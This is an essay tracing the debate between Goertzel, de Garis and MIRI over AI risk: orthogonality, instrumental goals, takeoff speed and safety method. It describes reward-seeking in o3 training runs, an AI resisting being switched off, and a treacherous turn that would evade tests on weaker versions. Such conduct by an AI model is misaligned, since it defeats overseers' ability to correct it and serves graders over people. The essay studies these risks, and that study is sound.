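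If the chance of disaster is 8 per cent, the Scary Idea is false, because disaster is not very probable, but that doesn't settle whether to build the AGI. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2010, so an 8 per cent chance of losing all of them amounts to 544 million deaths on average. Roughly 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year. Even if AGI would end all death as soon as it arrived, an assumption very generous to Goertzel, the doubter should be willing to wait about ten years if waiting would remove the danger, or five if it would remove half. On the same assumptions, the believer should be willing to wait about 85 years. Anyone who also counts the people who might live in later centuries should be willing to wait much longer.

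There are also reasons to go ahead with AGI. If other technologies had a 15 per cent chance of ending humanity and AGI would prevent it, taking an 8 per cent risk from AGI would be sensible. Waiting is also useless if somebody less careful builds AGI in the meantime. Goertzel found this second argument nearly decisive because he thought no one would voluntarily halt technological progress.

A Less Wrong commenter made a cruder calculation. He valued continued AI development at one if it went well and minus one million if it ended humanity, and assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The expected value was about minus 10,000, so he wanted AI developers to stop and work on Friendliness. Another user called this Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how one acts. Others replied that 1 per cent is not a tiny chance. The better objection was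 that he had not asked whether stopping would reduce the risk. A careful team that stops makes its own AGI safer, but also makes it more likely that someone else will build one first.

### De Garis and the artilects

Hugo de Garis had spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains from neural networks that he evolved rather than designed by hand. In *The Artilect War*, he predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate world politics later this century. He called supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans.

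In August 2012 de Garis published an essay in the magazine accusing the Institute, and transhumanists generally, of being deluded about AI. The technology site 33rd Square covered it on 21 August in *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), which sets out the essay's five arguments against Friendly AI.

De Garis began with the "the tail wagging the dog" objection. An artilect might be trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person, and he thought it ridiculous to suppose that people could foresee its motives and keep it friendly through all its later changes. But if Yudkowsky was right that an AI judges any new goals by its present ones, greater intelligence gives it no obvious reason to drop its present ones. De Garis needed to explain why the goals would change, and the gap in ability does not explain that. The gap still matters because a much cleverer machine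 may satisfy its goals by means its designers never thought of. And if people cannot foresee an artilect's motives, they also cannot know that it will be hostile.

De Garis's argument from unpredictable complexity was better. He expected artilects to be enormous neural networks modelled on the brain, too complex for anyone to understand. People could find out what one would do only by running it, and if it turned out to be unfriendly, it would be too late. He had made a version of this argument in a paper that was online by 1999, writing that people could never be sure of artilects' attitudes towards them, because artilects would have "unfathomable complexity" and might modify themselves.

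He contrasted these networks with conventional computers, whose behaviour he considered rigidly predictable. But a neural network can run on a conventional computer, and a program that follows fixed rules can still be unpredictable to its programmer. A guarantee doesn't always require prediction, either. A programmer may be unable to guess a chess program's next move and still prove that the move will be legal. Friendliness is far harder to define than a legal chess move, though, and I think his argument is the best of the five. Goertzel relied on a similar one.

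De Garis also predicted that Terran politicians would refuse to take the Institute's word for anything with so much at stake. They would outlaw artilects before anyone could build one, so he concluded that money given to the Institute was wasted. 33rd Square called this by far his weakest argument and replied that someone with the ability and the will would build one anyway. The prediction also fits badly with his expectation that the dispute over artilects would end in a war that killed billions of people, since an effective ban would be unlikely to lead to such a war. If a ban failed, people would have more need of a safe design.

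He also worried about mutations, in which cosmic rays could damage the molecular-scale circuits of a friendly artilect and change its goals. Engineers can guard against random damage, for instance by storing three copies of the goals and going by the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupted together is about three in a trillion. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would have good reason to take such precautions itself. Random damage is also more likely to break a program than to give it a coherent new purpose. De Garis was right, though, that no proof about software alone can cover faults in the hardware.

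De Garis's last argument was that "evolutionary engineering" was inevitable. He had genetic algorithms in mind, which produce many variants of a design, keep those that score best on some test, and combine and alter them to make the next generation. The engineer may not understand how the resulting design works, so if people make artilects this way, it will be very difficult to guarantee anything about their goals. But the Institute could accept this difficulty and treat it as a reason to find another method. De Garis's claim depends on his forecast that no other method would produce artilects first.

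### The drowning of humanity

The essay ended with his complaint against transhumanists in general, which a blog reposted that October. In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, de Garis (2012) wrote that they busied themselves with longer lives and better memories while artilects were about to make such improvements trivial. He calculated that a cubic millimetre of sand, with every atom handling one bit and switching in a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), could process a quintillion times as much information as a human brain.

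De Garis's arithmetic is about right, if a little low. A cubic millimetre of quartz contains nearly 10<sup>20</sup> atoms, which at that speed would process nearly 10<sup>35</sup> bits a second, against his estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> for the brain. But if every switch erased a bit at room temperature, thermodynamics would require the grain of sand to give off more than 200 trillion watts, over ten times the power that all of humanity was using in 2012. His main point survives because a machine a billion times slower would still far outdo a brain, but the calculation has no bearing on what goals the machine would have.

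De Garis called transhumanists childishly optimistic and suspected that they ignored the war he predicted because they could not bear to think about it. This was a fair criticism of some of what the magazine published, but it fit the Institute poorly, since Goertzel had been annoyed by how pessimistic the Institute was.

Goertzel and de Garis both thought that nobody could guarantee a friendly superintelligence, partly because a powerful mind would be unpredictable. Goertzel concluded that researchers should proceed carefully and openly, while de Garis concluded that artilects could not be made safe at all. Yet in his 2005 book de Garis had sided with the Cosmists, who wanted to build them. The two men differed most over what people could learn in time. Goertzel expected to study an artificial toddler and discover what would make its successors safe. De Garis thought that nobody would understand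 a system once it approached human intelligence, and that the first clear evidence of its intentions might come too late.

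## Where the sides parted, and what later evidence shows

In 2012 Goertzel put his complaints to the Institute's director, Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser began their written exchange on 13 January, and it lasted until May. It appeared on Less Wrong in two parts, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) and *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). H+ Magazine ran the interview on 5 May under the title "How dangerous is artificial intelligence?", according to the references in Goertzel's 2015 answer to Bostrom.

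Muehlhauser opened with a list of views he thought they shared, and Goertzel disputed none of them. Both thought that involuntary death was bad and that technology could prevent it, that people could improve themselves by merging with machines, and that AGI was likely this century. They agreed that humanity was on a risky course anyway, because people are often stupid and unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. They expected AGI to transform the world completely, whether the takeoff was slow or hard. They thought it might end humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and that a good result would take careful effort.

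### An argument nobody had written down

They reached the Scary Idea after two months of writing. Goertzel said his 2010 post still gave his basic opinion. Anissimov had since promised him a systematic argument that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone, but neither he nor anyone else at the Institute had produced it.

Goertzel also described a guest lecture Anna Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit Friendliness theory was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody proposed to build a random mind, and she fell back on saying that the risk was above zero and the stakes were very high. He said he'd had much the same argument with Yudkowsky,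 Vassar, Emerson, McCabe and Anissimov.

Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Showing only that the risk is above zero falls well short of that standard.

Goertzel asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied the same day that the view was common at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalize the argument and write up whatever he still believed afterward. He and Salamon had already written a paper on the basics, which concluded that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel found that conclusion "nearly obvious" because of the word "could".

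Goertzel was almost as critical of his own position. He wrote at the end of the second part of the dialogue that he strongly believed OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but that he could fully argue only that it might. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That fairly describes how societies behave, but it doesn't show that they should behave this way when a failed project could kill people who had no say in it.

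### Can a very intelligent agent have any goal?

Goertzel had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he used this definition in his own work. The definition allows any complex goal, and his example was reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. The example bothered him because the goal seemed stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that could explain why.

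Muehlhauser based his reply on orthogonality, the idea that what an agent wants is separate from how good it is at getting it. His own definition of intelligence, efficient optimization across many domains, made the same separation. He wrote that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid when judged by Goertzel's goals, but not when judged by the goals of a machine that had it. He suggested dropping the word and asking whether a machine with this goal and vastly superhuman abilities would decide to change it. He thought this unlikely, for much the same reason Yudkowsky had given in the magazine.

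Goertzel gave a better answer in March, when he doubted that anyone could build such a machine. He argued that consulting an explicit goal takes a lot of computing, so a real mind would run partly on unconscious processes that the goal did not control, and these might shift it from some goals to others. He also tried to explain what he meant by a stupid goal. A highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to adopt the Mickey Mouse goal, he thought, if people let it interact freely with the world and revise its main goals from experience. He had no rigorous argument for this, and pointed out that the Institute had none for its side either.

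In April they turned to a paper in which Bostrom defended orthogonality. Goertzel thought it might be true in principle but asked who cared. He instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely correlated in the actual world. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi, and Goertzel thought this unlikely because the task needs so little intelligence. A commenter on the dialogue replied that people already devote their working lives to pi and build supercomputers to calculate it.

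Goertzel was right that what is possible in principle is a poor guide to what people will build. But a correlation between intelligence and goals would be reassuring only if very intelligent machines tended to have goals that were good for people, and he had not shown that they would.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about what a machine would do on the way to its goal. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival and more resources. Goertzel thought this followed only if AIs competed with each other or evolved through something like natural selection. Muehlhauser had the stronger case here, because a machine that makes plans can work out that it will not reach its goal if somebody switches it off. Goertzel had a stronger case when he questioned how common such behaviour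 would be. Bostrom had said it would occur across a "wide range" of goals, and in 2015 Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

Goertzel returned to the subject in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (Goertzel, 2025), after Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. He argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had shown that intelligence and values are not independent of each other. He wrote that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans sympathize more widely than most other mammals. He added that developers can influence language models' behaviour through training, which suggests that machines can learn values.

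This last point helps his case for optimism but weakens his case against orthogonality. If developers can give similar models different values by training them differently, a model's intelligence does not fix its values. The mammals are weak evidence too, because they share an evolutionary history of caring for their young that no AI has. Language models do support his old complaint about random minds, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but they may still describe what people value accurately without acting on it.

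*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) bears on how training changes what a model acts on. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's attempts and training strengthened whatever scored well. The run included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. If a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, it is doing more than repeating habits that happened to score well. Later versions acted more in line with what they had been taught the grader wanted.

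The result supports Goertzel's Interdependency Thesis, because training meant to make the model more capable also changed its goals. But it goes against the hope he attached to the thesis, since the model became more inclined to please its grader and less inclined to serve the people it was supposed to serve. Pleasing a grader is still very different from the Mickey Mouse example, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

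It is closer to what a critic of the Institute described in the comments on the dialogue. He wrote that an AI perceives the world only through its sensors, so one paperclip in a box of mirrors might satisfy a machine meant to make paperclips. He thought this made the Institute's fears ridiculous. This kind of self-deception would be less comforting if the machine had to control its graders to keep getting good scores.

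Goertzel conceded more in 2026, when Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, interviewed him for *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He began by calling orthogonality "a very dishonest and misleading idea". But when Shapira asked about its weakest form, he agreed that a very intelligent AI with repugnant values was probably possible. He was less sure that such AIs were common among possible minds, and thought what mattered was whether people would build one. He had also tried to show mathematically that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but had not convinced himself.

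Little of the dispute about Mickey Mouse then remains. If a superintelligence may keep bad goals, a great deal depends on the goals its makers give it, as Yudkowsky had argued all along. An experiment based on Goertzel's definition of a stupid goal could settle the rest. Researchers would give increasingly capable systems kind, cruel and pointless goals, let them revise those goals, and see which goals they ended up with. Orthogonality would be true in practice as well as in principle if the most capable systems kept their original goals, but only in principle if they became compassionate whatever goals they started with.

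### Would takeoff be sudden or gradual?

The dialogue barely covers the speed of takeoff, since the list of agreements allowed for either a fast or a slow one. Yudkowsky argued about it at much greater length with the economist Robin Hanson, in blog posts from 2008 and in person in 2011. Their book collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

In a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes, Yudkowsky gave a simple calculation for a sudden takeoff. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that AIs as intelligent as people take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky expected computers to match the human brain in 2021, though he later repudiated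 parts of the essay.

The calculation assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose instead that half of the original two years is spent building factories and waiting for experiments, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1½ years, 1¼ years and so on, but never less than one year. Ten years is enough for eight doublings, or a 256-fold increase. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but people would have time to notice it and perhaps to intervene.

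Goertzel has moved towards the Institute's view on a hard takeoff. In 2010 he said he could not estimate the odds of one with any confidence. In 2015, discussing Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, he thought the gap would be significantly less than 16 years. By 2026 he expected a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI. He told Shapira that the increase might take only a week if the AGI were not cautious about altering itself.

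He said the AGI could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own software, and that a year or two later better chips could add roughly another factor of a hundred. Together these would make it 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient. His estimate for chips assumes that small changes to existing factories would be enough. If the AGI needed new factories, the better chips could take much longer.

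Goertzel cited his own work as evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, from around mid-2025, he said that some technical jobs that would once have taken him five days now took one. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Dr. Ben Goertzel Discusses*, he estimated that AI tools had made prototyping 20 to 50 times faster. He said he had used AI before breakfast that morning to write about ten programs testing versions of an algorithm he had invented. Each program would once have taken half a day.

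These are one enthusiast's estimates, and they cover only part of a researcher's work. If prototyping takes a fifth of a project's time, making it 50 times faster shortens the whole project by just under 20 per cent. Goertzel also came up with the algorithm himself. His experience suggests acceleration, because AI was shortening the work of making AI, but it is weak evidence for a hard takeoff, in which the AI would do all of that work.

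A better test would time complete cycles of research in which AI chooses the question, invents the method, runs the experiments and judges the results. If each cycle produced a similar improvement and took much less time than the one before, with no sign of a lower limit, a sudden takeoff would be likely. If cycle times levelled off because experiments or manufacturing couldn't go any faster, takeoff would be more gradual. Researchers would need to see the trend early, since a sudden takeoff might leave them no time to act.

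### Theory first, or experiments on early systems?

Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason. Muehlhauser's standard was logic, probability theory and decision theory, together with what psychologists know about how people fall short of it. Goertzel said he was a huge fan of logic and science, but did not think probability theory was uniquely correct.

One argument for probability theory comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and a dry day is also 60 per cent likely. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. The physicist Richard Cox argued instead from axioms, one of which requires that different ways of reaching a conclusion give the same estimate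 of its truth.

Goertzel objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could satisfy Cox's axiom. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science works better than faith because it approximates that ideal more closely. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is extremely limited, and that Muehlhauser was therefore relying on faith too.

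Goertzel was right about the missing theorem, but in practice he and Muehlhauser were not so far apart. Goertzel's OpenCog design included a reasoning engine based on probability, and Muehlhauser agreed that no machine could use the ideal methods exactly. Goertzel was less convincing when he cited precognition, which he strongly suspected was real, as something current science handles badly. Muehlhauser asked whether Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, stopped being true for precognition.

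Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed in a similar way about safety. Muehlhauser wanted to start from the ideal and build approximations to it. Goertzel expected a finished OpenCog to be childlike at first, and thought that teaching it would matter as much as programming it. In 2015 he applied the same approach to what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. He suggested studying less intelligent AIs to find out what makes such turns likely. But an AI planning to turn only when it is strong would behave well in experiments on its weaker versions.

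In the title of a May 2024 blog post, Goertzel called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept". But he later told Shapira that he had spent much of 2025 on a mathematical analysis of whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its goals. He convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence with the right design very probably would, roughly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove the same for a machine about as intelligent as a person, which would find it much harder to model itself.

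This was a change from 2015, when he agreed that an AGI free to modify itself would probably end up with different goals. That year he summarized the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in six claims and mostly accepted the first four, including that one. He partly accepted that a superintelligence's goals would probably have little in common with human values, but doubted that this would end humanity.

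By Goertzel's account, MIRI ran into the same obstacle. Its researchers wrote good papers about AIXI, an idealized agent that needs unlimited computing power, but they learned little from this theory about machines barely large enough for general intelligence. Goertzel's own proof does not cover the period he considered most dangerous. He told Shapira that the greatest danger would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would try to use AGIs for their own ends.

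Goertzel's recent experiments show the kind of problem a more practical approach can find. OmegaClaw, an AI agent developed by his team, combines a language model with a long-term memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. It sometimes misunderstood its user's request and did the wrong thing, and it occasionally changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team then had it copy itself and test changes on the copy. This is a modest success for Goertzel's method, since the fault appeared in a system too weak to do much damage and was easy to fix. But a copy that works well and has slightly different goals may be harder to notice than one that stops working.

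Some Less Wrong commenters had wanted early AGIs to run in a sealed environment. Goertzel found that OmegaClaw was useful partly because it could look things up on the internet, and that a comparable system with limited data was much less interesting. The results from Højmark and colleagues also support Goertzel's experimental method, more than they support his optimism, because the researchers measured a change during training that no one could have measured through theory alone.

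Goertzel's 2010 plan relied on decades of experiments with early AGIs. If his current view of takeoff is right, researchers will have six to twelve months to study a human-level AGI before something much more capable exists. A faster takeoff strengthens the case for having a theory ready. But when Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, Goertzel said yes, because he thought his own group would reach AGI first. Asked for the probability of doom, he jokingly offered "π percent" and said there was no rational way to estimate it. Yet choosing to speed up research assumes the added risk is worth taking, even without an estimate of it.

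MIRI's best-known claim has also narrowed. The Scary Idea covered any AGI without a design shown in advance to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". A commenter on Goertzel's reply pointed this out when Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. Experiments on current models are directly relevant to the newer claim.

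Researchers could best test those experiments by using them to predict what more capable models do. They could study one generation of models, write down how the next will behave when it has a chance to deceive them or alter its own goals, and then check. A long run of correct predictions would favour Goertzel's approach, while repeated surprises from models that had passed earlier tests would favour waiting for a theory. A proof that covered a real machine of about human intelligence would be a much stronger result for the other side. Goertzel thinks the main obstacle to such a proof is the lack of a usable formal description of the human world.
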